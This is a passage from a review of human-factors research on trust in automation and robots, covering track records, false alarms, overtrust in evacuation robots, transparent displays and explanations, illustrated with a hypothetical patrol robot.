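Much of the research on trust and track records goes back to experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), they had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant, with a choice between manual and automatic control. Lee and Moray introduced faults and tracked participants' trust from run to run. Trust fell when faults appeared and recovered gradually. To predict trust, the researchers needed its earlier level as well as the plant's current performance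 and faults. This inertia is compatible with Bayesian learning, in which old evidence continues to count.

Their follow-up in 1994 added the operators' confidence in their own ability. Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real-world automation system, describes another result from the same simulated plant. Participants turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand. They therefore gave up poorly performing automation only if they also believed they could do better without it, much as the patrol leader has to compare the robot with the scout.

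### Expectations of perfection

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students searched images of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err.

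A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives this "perfect automation" schema as a possible reason why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. A sudden collapse in trust makes more sense if people also think a machine either works or doesn't, because someone who simply had long-standing confidence in it should treat one failure as an exception. Suppose a new user thinks there is an 80% chance that a machine never errs and a 20% chance that it is right only 60% of the time. The user expects it to succeed on 92% of tasks. One error rules out perfection, so that expectation immediately drops to 60%, however many successes came before.

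Rejecting an imperfect aid can still be the right decision. The same paper cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that people may do worse with an aid that is less than about 70–75% reliable than with no aid. That range is a rough guide, since the real threshold depends on how well the person performs alone, but it suggests that a patrol should be wary of a robot that is right 60% of the time in towns.

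Early failures may be especially damaging to trust. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues asked people how much they trusted a robot both while they were operating it and afterwards. Early drops in reliability reduced trust in ways that the final questionnaires did not show. An operator who stops using the robot at that point never sees the later successes that could correct the first impression, so an unlucky start can cause lasting disuse.

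### False alarms and misses

Warning systems can raise a false alarm when there is no danger or miss a real danger, and designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, false alarms are common in safety-related work because designers take a fail-safe approach, setting alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) say the same reasoning applies to sonar aids for finding underwater mines.

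Operators must decide whether to act when an alarm sounds and whether to assume that all is well when it is silent. Researchers on warning systems call the first behaviour compliance. They call the second reliance, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one.

An operator needs separate track records for deciding whether to trust an alarm and whether to trust a silence. The alarm described earlier sounds about 11 times in a thousand checks, once for a real fault, and its silences are always safe. By Bayesian estimate, the next alarm has a 2/13 (0.15) probability of being real, and the next silence has a 990/991 (0.999) probability of being safe. A careful operator would therefore doubt the alarms but not the silences.

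False alarms can reduce people's trust in a system's silence as well as in its alarms. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a second system. An aid prone to misses mainly made the students less willing to assume all was well when it was silent. An aid prone to false alarms had this effect too, but it also slowed their response to alarms and did more harm to their overall performance. One possible reason is that a false alarm interrupts the operator and is easy to recognise as a mistake, while a miss can go unnoticed.

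The fail-safe approach can therefore lead a team to catch fewer faults. If an alarm detects every fault but its operator responds to only 60% of alarms, the team catches 60% of faults. If another alarm detects only 90% of faults but gives so few false alarms that the operator responds 95% of the time, the team would catch 85.5%.

### What the meta-analyses found

Three meta-analyses have pooled the evidence on what affects trust in machines. Hancock, Billings and colleagues covered robots in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011). Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was 0.26, and the average standardized difference in experiments was 0.71. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, with a correlation of 0.34, as Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) note in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in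 Time-Critical Situations*. Only 10 articles were available for the correlations and 11 for the experimental analysis.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Schaefer and colleagues, extended the work to automation in general. The average standardized difference was 0.48 across 30 studies, and the average correlation was 0.34 across 16. Factors related to the automation had a standardized difference of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.41. Factors related to the person had a similar standardized difference (0.49) but a much lower correlation (0.16). Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues' *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) drew on 65 articles and found that an AI system's reliability and human-like design both significantly predicted trust in it.

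These results support the claim that better performance goes with more trust, but the averages are hard to apply to a particular machine. Automation-related factors include design features as well as reliability, so 0.53 is not the effect of reliability alone. The size of an experimental effect also depends on what the experimenters chose to compare. The difference in trust will be larger between robots that are right 95% and 50% of the time than between robots that are right 95% and 90% of the time, and an average over such comparisons doesn't give the effect for any one of them.

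Trust also does not translate directly into behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with an automated adviser, trust and compliance with the advice correlated at only 0.45. Environmental factors, which include the risks of the situation, may be decisive in an emergency, but Schaefer and colleagues had too few studies to estimate their effect.

### Following a robot that has already failed

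Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room. Sometimes it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

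All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller exploratory tests of worse failures. In some, the robot stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it directed people during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still obeyed. Robinette told R&D World that of 42 participants in all, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

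The same researchers had obtained nearly the opposite result on a screen. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2016), online participants followed a simulated robot through an office to a meeting room and then had 30 seconds to escape a fire. Among those whose robot had taken a direct route to the meeting, 71% followed it to an exit. Among those whose robot had taken a detour, 24% did. (The study mainly concerned apologies and promises, some of which won followers back.)

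The physical experiment was small. Only about 13 people had seen the robot perform badly, and although none of them refused to follow it, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 25%. That is far below the 76% who did not follow the unreliable robot on the screen, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that under time pressure, the robot became an authority figure. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in danger may be glad to share responsibility with a machine. The volunteers may also have treated the robot's earlier failure as irrelevant, reasoning that a robot labelled as an emergency guide would know the exits even if it was poor at finding conference rooms. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right. The robot's human-likeness and people's prior attitudes to automation might matter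 too, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from this line of research, lists both as unexplored.

The stakes can also affect whether people keep relying on a machine after their trust in it falls. Robinette and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to find their way out of two virtual mazes, with the option of using a robot guide in each. In one version, a quick exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. Of 60 people whose robot performed badly in the first maze, 42 used it again in the second, although reported trust fell by 53%. Some were curious, and others thought poor help was better than none. In a second version, participants had to imagine escaping an emergency within 60 seconds. Reported trust fell by the same amount, but only about half used the robot again.

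Whether the robot took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place made no difference in either version. Robinette and colleagues conclude that people respond to whether a robot fails, not how it fails. In the emergency version, however, anyone who stayed with the robot ran out of time after either failure, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether people distinguish mild errors from severe ones.

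In these experiments, observed reliability had a large effect on reliance in the virtual emergencies, a modest one when a dollar was at stake, and no visible effect in the smoke-filled corridor. People therefore don't always rely on a machine in proportion to the reliability they have observed, and a team can't assume that its members will stop following a machine because they have seen it fail.

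### Learning where a machine fails

A record of errors is most useful when it reveals a pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced the idea of an error boundary, which separates the cases a machine gets right from those it gets wrong. Their participants worked on a simulated assembly line and decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on each product. Teams did better when a few features described the boundary and the machine erred consistently within it. For example, an invoice agent that fails on all handwritten invoices has a simpler and more consistent boundary than one that fails on a third of the handwritten invoices from certain suppliers, and only in some months.

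An update can also move these boundaries. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which a better model made the team perform worse. This could happen to the patrol if an update raised the robot's accuracy in towns from 60% to 80% but lowered it in open ground from 90% to 80%. With missions split equally between the two, the robot's average would rise from 75% to 80%. But if the leader continued to use the robot only in open ground, the team's accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 77.5%. Even if the leader adapted and used the robot everywhere, the team would reach only 80%, because the robot would no longer have the strength in open ground that complemented the scout.

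Generative AI's boundaries are harder to learn because it can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. Earlier studies found that people judged a system less accurate when its errors fell on easy tasks. The bidding experiment mentioned earlier, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether such errors also reduce use. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and receive 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

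Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants found both patterns of error equally clear. People may accept a machine with unfamiliar weaknesses if they can see those weaknesses.

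The bids also fell less than the Bayesian estimate would predict. The estimated chance of success is 0.83 after one error in ten and 0.50 after five, a difference worth about 17 cents when success pays 50 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. This looks very different from the sudden collapse of trust that the idea of a perfect-automation schema suggests. Participants probably already had firm opinions about AI from everyday use, so ten more examples did little to change them. They also had to write their own instructions for the tool, and their doubts about doing that well would not depend on the errors they had watched.

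### Credit for catching an error

Machines also check people's work, and a successful check is part of their track record. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 participants to play students planning their courses with a human advisor. The advisor either made no mistake or overlooked an invalid course. In some versions, an AI assistant checked the plan, either automatically or when the advisor asked. The final schedule was always correct.

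The advisor's mistake lowered participants' trust in the advisor and their willingness to use the advisor again. Catching the mistake did not significantly increase participants' trust in the AI assistant. It also made no significant difference whether the assistant monitored the conversation automatically or waited for the advisor to ask.

The assistant performed correctly whether or not there was an error to find, which may explain why it gained no trust for correcting the human advisor's error, even though the advisor lost trust for making it. If participants counted each case as one success, the estimate would be 0.67 in both, and trust should not differ. Catching an error is stronger evidence of ability, since an assistant that never flagged anything would also look correct when there was nothing to flag, but participants apparently gave this difference little weight. Only 109 of them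 had an AI assistant to rate, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Because the assistant never erred, the experiment also could not show whether people would have punished it more or less than the advisor.

### Deciding which teammate acts

Sometimes a team must decide whether to let a machine act before seeing what it will do. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. In one part of the game, anyone could interrupt a question to answer it, but if the answer was wrong, the whole team lost points and was shut out. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering, and the researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an AI answer.

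The players knew nothing about the agents at first but learned by watching them. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than the researchers estimate they would have scored otherwise, and the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But their timing was poor. They muted too late in 73% of cases, often after the agent had already cost them points, and too early in 18%, by almost ten questions on average. When one agent answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

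In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then settled on a final answer. Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 of these decisions. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's 59.4%, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%. When one AI agreed with the team's mistake, teams failed to adopt the other's correct answer in 64.5% of opportunities. Over the rounds, teams became much better at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed.

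The players were skilled and got quick feedback in a familiar game, so people in other settings may learn more slowly. Their agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind those of late 2026. Muting a stronger agent would be worthwhile less often, and its errors would be rarer, so players would take longer to see a pattern in them.

Nalisnick and colleagues study a setting in which a separate decision-maker assigns each case to either a person or a model. The person should handle a case whenever they are more likely than the model to be right on it, but the decision-maker knows the person's accuracy only as an average over groups of similar cases. They prove that, ties aside, the decision-maker minimises the team's errors if and only if its grouping separates the cases the person should handle from those the model should handle. In the patrol example,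 the decision-maker meets this condition if it groups missions by terrain, but not if it treats all missions as alike.

The more expert a person is, and the more finely their accuracy varies from case to case, the more a decision-maker must know about that accuracy. In the extreme, the decision-maker would have to know enough to do the person's job. It may also be unable to get some of the relevant knowledge. Suppose the human scout has walked a quarter of the open-ground routes before and is right 96% of the time on those but 68% of the time on the rest, which still averages 75%. The robot is right 90% of the time on all of them. A leader who knows only the terrain should always send the robot and will get 90%. A leader who also knew which routes the scout had walked would get 91.5%. The leader could close that gap by asking the scout, but not by recording more missions by terrain alone.

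## Transparency: what a teammate can see

A team can use a machine's track record to estimate how likely it is to fail, but not to tell whether it is about to fail now. If the patrol's scouting robot is right 60% of the time in towns, that figure covers both clear streets and streets where smoke is blocking its camera. Transparency could help by showing teammates the machine's current state, aims, plans, limits and uncertainty. Experiments suggest that it often does, although it seems to help people accept good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice.

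### Showing, explaining and disclosing

People use "transparency" for several different practices. A machine can show what it is doing, such as when the robot's map displays its position, its next stop and the areas it cannot see. It can give reasons for an output, such as why it marked a doorway as a threat. Its maker can also disclose how it was built and tested, for example by publishing the sources of the training images and the test conditions.

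A patrol could have any one of these without the others. The maker might publish a complete account of the training data for a robot whose screen stays blank throughout the mission. That account would help an army decide whether to buy the robot, but a patrol couldn't use it to find out that dust had just covered the camera.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. For example, a machine discloses information when it reports "Battery at 20%, turning back", and clarifies it by adding that the climb used more power than expected. Most experiments on transparent displays don't keep to this distinction, because they count the machine's reasons among the things a display should show.

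### The situation-awareness model

Many of these experiments use a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), which was developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment. Endsley distinguishes perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues list what a machine's display should contain to help a person do each of these with respect to the machine.

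Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered (such as fuel or impassable ground) and the features of the situation that help it. Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. The table applies the model to the scouting robot as it enters a village.

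| Level | What the patrol wants to know | What the robot would display |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State and aims | What is it doing? | Its position on the map; next stop, the bridge; battery at 60%; a possible threat marked in one doorway |
| 2. Reasoning | Why is it doing that? | It is following the orchard wall because the main road has no cover; parked lorries hide two side streets from its camera |
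| 3. Projection and uncertainty | What will probably happen? | It should reach the bridge in 12 minutes with 45% battery; its reports from streets like these are right about six times in ten |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning in between.

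Chen and colleagues also describe a display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a research robot that accompanies foot soldiers. Icons on a satellite view of the possible routes mark what the robot needs, what might harm it and what would help it. A blue icon with a mobile phone mast means the robot lacks information about signal strength. A hazard icon might warn that rough ground could make the robot overheat, and a green eye means nothing blocks its view.

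### Displaying uncertainty

Uncertainty is the hardest part of Level 3 to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks like a fivefold improvement. Chen and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on the best format. They suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, and they cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which colours and symbols for uncertainty helped more than a single probability did. Adding projected flight paths to that display did not significantly improve accuracy further.

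They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. This could worsen calibration, since "90% likely to succeed" may lead to more reliance than the equivalent "10% likely to fail".

A warning of uncertainty is most useful when it changes what the person ought to do. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a University of Western Australia experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an automated adviser recommending one. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). On average, these labels did not affect accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students who saw them accepted less advice when confidence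 was low, so they avoided more of the adviser's mistakes but also rejected more of its good recommendations.

With only two options, advice that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, so a student with no other information should follow it. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Pilots who saw the confidence display were less likely to follow wrong advice.

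### Experiments with planning agents

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran an influential early test of the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students managed a group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent suggested which vehicles to send and by what routes. The display showed Level 1 information alone, Levels 1 and 2, or all three levels, including uncertainty. With all three, the students were best at accepting the agent's correct suggestions and rejecting its incorrect ones. They also reported more trust in the agent as transparency increased, without becoming slower or feeling a heavier workload.

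Later experiments in the same line of research had less uniform results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a near-replication by Stowers and colleagues that separated uncertainty from the other projections. Participants again performed best when all the information was displayed, and they also trusted the agent's ability to analyse information more. But this time they took longer to respond when they had more to read.

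Another experiment tested the display for the Autonomous Squad Member. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four versions of the display. Adding Level 3 projections helped them understand the robot's reasoning and predict what it would do. Adding markers of uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload was about the same with all four versions.

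In a third project, participants guided a convoy with the help of RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendations, a second also saw the reason for each, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information. The second group was less likely than the first to follow RoboLeader uncritically, and it chose better routes. The third group showed neither improvement, possibly because an hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret.

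In a follow-up where participants had information about both the original and proposed routes, RoboLeader's reasons brought no general benefit. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when given reasons. Reasons may be most useful to people who have little other information for judging a recommendation.

### More agreement or better judgement

A transparent display can improve a team's results without making anyone a better judge of the machine. Suppose a machine's advice is right 75% of the time, and its users accept 80% of the good advice and reject 60% of the bad. They will be right in 75% of cases. If a new display raises their acceptance of good advice to 88% and changes nothing else, they will be right in 81%. But if the display simply makes them readier to agree, they might accept 88% of the good advice and reject only 47% of the bad. Their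 accuracy would still rise to 78%, because the machine is usually right.

Researchers separate these effects with a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which reflects how well people distinguish good advice from bad, regardless of how readily they agree in general. In the example, d′ starts at about 1.1. It rises to 1.4 when people accept more of the good advice but no more of the bad, and stays at 1.1 when they become more willing to accept all advice.

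*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found both effects. Students compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot them, and had to allow for conditions such as rain. The less transparent display showed how heavily the adviser weighted each quality. The more transparent one added bar charts of the adviser's calculations, with a symbol for each condition included in them, so a missing rain symbol meant that the adviser had left out the rain.

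With the charts, students accepted more good advice, decided faster and felt a lower workload. Their ability to tell good advice from bad improved by 0.39 standard deviations without the confidence labels and by 0.32 with them. Their readiness to agree rose by 0.63 and 0.45, respectively. They did not reject more of the bad advice, even though the mistakes behind it were now on the screen. The paper cites two earlier experiments that found the same bias towards agreement, and one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

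A second experiment from the same university, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), again found that a more transparent display led to more accurate use of the advice, better decision times, lower workload and higher trust. It also tested a prompt to take time and check the display carefully, which appeared when a participant's trust did not match the adviser's performance. The prompt did not make participants' use of the advice more accurate. Showing people the evidence and reminding them to check it may therefore not be enough to get them to look for errors.

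### A contrary result from the cockpit

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on display, unless the display also did some of the operator's calculations. An experiment by Helldin and colleagues, mentioned in the 2018 review, provides some evidence of such an increase. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but also slowed them down and increased their workload.

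In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report a similar drawback for pilots. They had 24 army aviators perform four tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. Automation could take over a task when a model estimated that the pilot's workload was too high. In the transparent version, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds for switching the automation on and off, and pilots could adjust some of the settings. The other version had no panel.

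Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and did not significantly affect trust. They recommend hiding such information by default during demanding flights. Trust depended more on whether pilots could accept or decline each handover.

Unless the published averages contain an error, the experiment by Vogl and colleagues is weak evidence that transparency adds to workload. Pilots' own ratings of workload averaged 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. The reported effect comes mainly from two performance measures, multitasking efficiency and attention to the warning lights. Both were scored so that higher numbers mean more workload, yet the averages were lower with the panel (−0.80 against −0.63 for multitasking). Taken at face value, this means the panel reduced workload. The report also concludes that the panel made pilots worse at anticipating what would happen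 next, but they scored higher on those questions with the panel (0.63 out of 1) than without it (0.29). Their understanding of the current situation did get worse with the panel, falling from 0.78 to 0.70.

### Why the findings disagree

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments. People who supervised machines or responded to their proposals tended to perform better and be more aware of the situation when the machines were more transparent, without added workload. The 2024 Western Australian paper cites *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) in support of a similar conclusion.

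In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This result doesn't rule out an average effect, and transparency may still help in some settings.

The experiments differ a great deal in what people were doing and what the fuller display added.

| Experiment | Participants' job | What the fuller display added | Effect on workload |
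|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Accept or reject an agent's plans | Reasons, projected results and uncertainty | None |
| Autonomous Squad Member | Watch for threats and keep track of a robot | Reasons, projected results and uncertainty | None |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Choose between two vehicles, one mission at a time | The adviser's calculations | Lower |
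| Vogl and colleagues | Perform four cockpit tasks at once | A panel with the workload estimate and thresholds | Higher on the combined measure, unchanged in pilots' ratings |

The most plausible explanation is that transparency helps when the information bears directly on the decision. The Western Australian charts showed students the calculation they had to judge. The aviators' panel showed when the automation would step in, but not how well it would perform the task it was taking over.

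The charts also showed scores already adjusted for rain and other conditions, which students otherwise had to work out themselves. This probably explains why they felt less workload when the adviser's results were on the screen, and it may also explain why they didn't catch more mistakes. They would have to repeat the calculation to discover that a score was wrong, and they have less reason to do that when they are given a finished score.

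Competing tasks probably matter too, since a pilot who looks at an extra panel must look away from something else. But they can't be the whole explanation, because people who watched for threats while following the squad robot reported no extra workload. The position of the information might explain the difference. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that results varied with how far designers had built transparency into the main display, and the aviators' panel was separate from their four tasks.

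Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The aviators were professionals and most other participants were students, but the Western Australian paper notes that studies of experts in nuclear plants, ship navigation and other fields have generally supported transparency. The experiments in the table differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

### A robot that leaves the planned route

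Transparency may matter most when a machine does something unexpected. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 82 people, mostly university students, who followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies, and count suspicious barrels on the way. The robot crossed a river by the bridge in training, as planned, but in the real mission it turned off early towards the riverbed.

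For half the participants, the robot gave spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it changed route without saying anything. At the end, some participants in each group read that they had arrived two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed. This design let Kox and colleagues separate the effect of transparency from the effect of reaching the goal.

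Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. After an unexpected turn, ratings fell if the robot had been silent but stayed stable if it had explained the turn. This left a gap of 1.2 points, which had narrowed to 0.8 by the end. Success or failure then made a difference of 1.6 points, and this effect was not significantly different whether or not the robot had explained itself. The updates didn't affect workload or the counting of barrels.

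The updates also made no difference in training, when the robot behaved as expected. Kox and colleagues suggest that participants did not need the updates because they had already learned the plan from a demonstration. If so, a robot might need to give updates only when it departs from the plan, which could limit the workload for its human teammates.

Only the transparent robot spoke, so its voice may have contributed to the effect. The effect did not appear in training, which counts against this, although a voice might matter more at a moment of surprise. Participants also had to stay with the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

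It also doesn't show that the preserved trust was accurate. In the missions that failed, the robot's explanation was wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried. Participants who heard it kept trusting a robot that was leading them into quicksand, while those who saw the detour without an explanation became more wary. In the successful missions, the same explanation prevented an unjustified loss of trust. The explanation raised trust in both cases, and participants couldn't check it or tell the cases apart until the end.

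### When trust should fall

If a display reveals that a machine is weaker than people thought, their trust in it should fall. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect transparency to increase trust in general. The aim is for people to use the machine when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

The patrol example shows why it is misleading to judge a display by trust alone. Suppose the leader thinks the robot is right 75% of the time everywhere and always follows it. A new display shows the robot's true accuracy, which is 90% in open ground and 60% in towns. The leader keeps using the robot in open ground but in towns switches to the human scout, who is right 75% of the time.

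| Where researchers test the display | Leader's estimate of the robot's accuracy | Team's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground only | Rises from 75% to 90% | Stays at 90% |
| Towns only | Falls from 75% to 60% | Rises from 60% to 75% |
| Half in each | Stays at 75% on average | Rises from 75% to 82.5% |

If a study counted only higher trust as success, the display would appear to succeed in open ground, where it changed no decisions, and fail in towns, where it did the most good. A test that mixed the two settings would show no effect, because the rise and fall in trust would cancel out.

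Something similar happened in the first RoboLeader experiment. Participants who received a reason without its age made better decisions than those who received no reason or a reason with its age, but they reported less trust in the program.

Higher trust can still be a good sign. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* points out that people may come to trust a fairly unreliable machine more when it shows them where it is uncertain, because they learn that it can detect its own limits. The patrol leader could reasonably trust a robot more for flagging its doubtful reports from towns, while trusting each flagged report less. A questionnaire that measures only trust in the robot as a whole would miss the lower trust in flagged reports.

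In the 2024 Western Australian experiment, the adviser was right 75% of the time with either display, so students' trust rose even though the advice was no more accurate. Some of the increase was probably justified, because students had been rejecting good advice and the charts helped them accept more of it. But they followed bad advice about as often as before, and their trust ratings did not reflect this.

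## Explainability: giving reasons for an output

A patrol leader who can see a robot's position, plans and level of certainty may still want to know why it marked a particular doorway as a threat. An explanation is meant to tell the leader why and help them decide whether to believe the robot. In experiments, people given explanations tend to trust the machine slightly more, but their decisions are barely more accurate, and explanations can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations seem most useful when they give people a quick way to check an answer.

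### Explanation, interpretability and faithfulness

An explanation gives the reasons for a particular output in terms a person understands. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. A points system that adds two points for regular study and subtracts three for each failed class is interpretable, because anyone can redo the sum. A large neural network is not, so researchers often use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, calls these two approaches intrinsic and post-hoc ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Haag also distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which describe a model's general logic.

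A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. Suppose a model relies mainly on the father's job to predict that a student will fail a course, but the accompanying explanation cites poor attendance. The student may have attended poorly, and the explanation may sound sensible, but it is unfaithful if the model would have made the same prediction for a student with perfect attendance. One way to test faithfulness is to change the feature that the explanation cites and see whether the output changes. The points system needs little testing of this kind because its explanation is the same sum that produces the output.

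### One prediction explained in three ways

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, led by the US Army Research Laboratory, in which people predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course. One student in the study materials is 17, studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class, wants to go to university, has been absent twice and chose the school because it was close to home. Suppose a model gives this student an 80% chance of passing, compared with an average of 50% for all students. The table shows how three common types of explanation might account for this prediction. The figures and wording are invented.

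| Type | What it provides | Explanation for this student |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How far each input raised or lowered the prediction | No failed classes, +15 points; wants to go to university, +10; study time, +6; few absences, +3; chose the nearest school, −4 |
| Example-based | Similar cases and how they turned out | Three students with similar study time, few absences and no failed classes all passed |
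| Verbal rationale | Reasons in ordinary prose | "This student will probably pass, because they study regularly, have never failed a class and are motivated to go to university." |

Many experiments produce feature attributions with SHAP, which varies the inputs and measures how the output changes. The features' contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, which is 30 points here. Another common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would reverse the prediction, such as "If the student had failed two classes, the model would have predicted a fail."

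These explanations leave different questions open. The attribution does not explain why a wish to go to university should count for more than study time. The examples leave the reader to work out which similarities mattered. The verbal rationale is the easiest to read, but its form does not guarantee that it reflects the model's calculation.

### The argument for explanations

In 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched an explainable AI programme to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). Appropriate trust is close to calibrated trust, so explanations, like transparent displays, should sometimes lower trust. Rudin and colleagues, cited in the same paper, similarly say that an interpretable model may well produce distrust, and that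 it is valuable because it helps people decide whether to trust it.

The case for explanations as a route to appropriate trust can be set out as an argument:

1. An explanation reveals the reasons that produced an output.
2. People can judge whether those reasons are good.
3. Good reasons accompany right outputs, and bad reasons accompany wrong ones.
4. Therefore, explanations enable people to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

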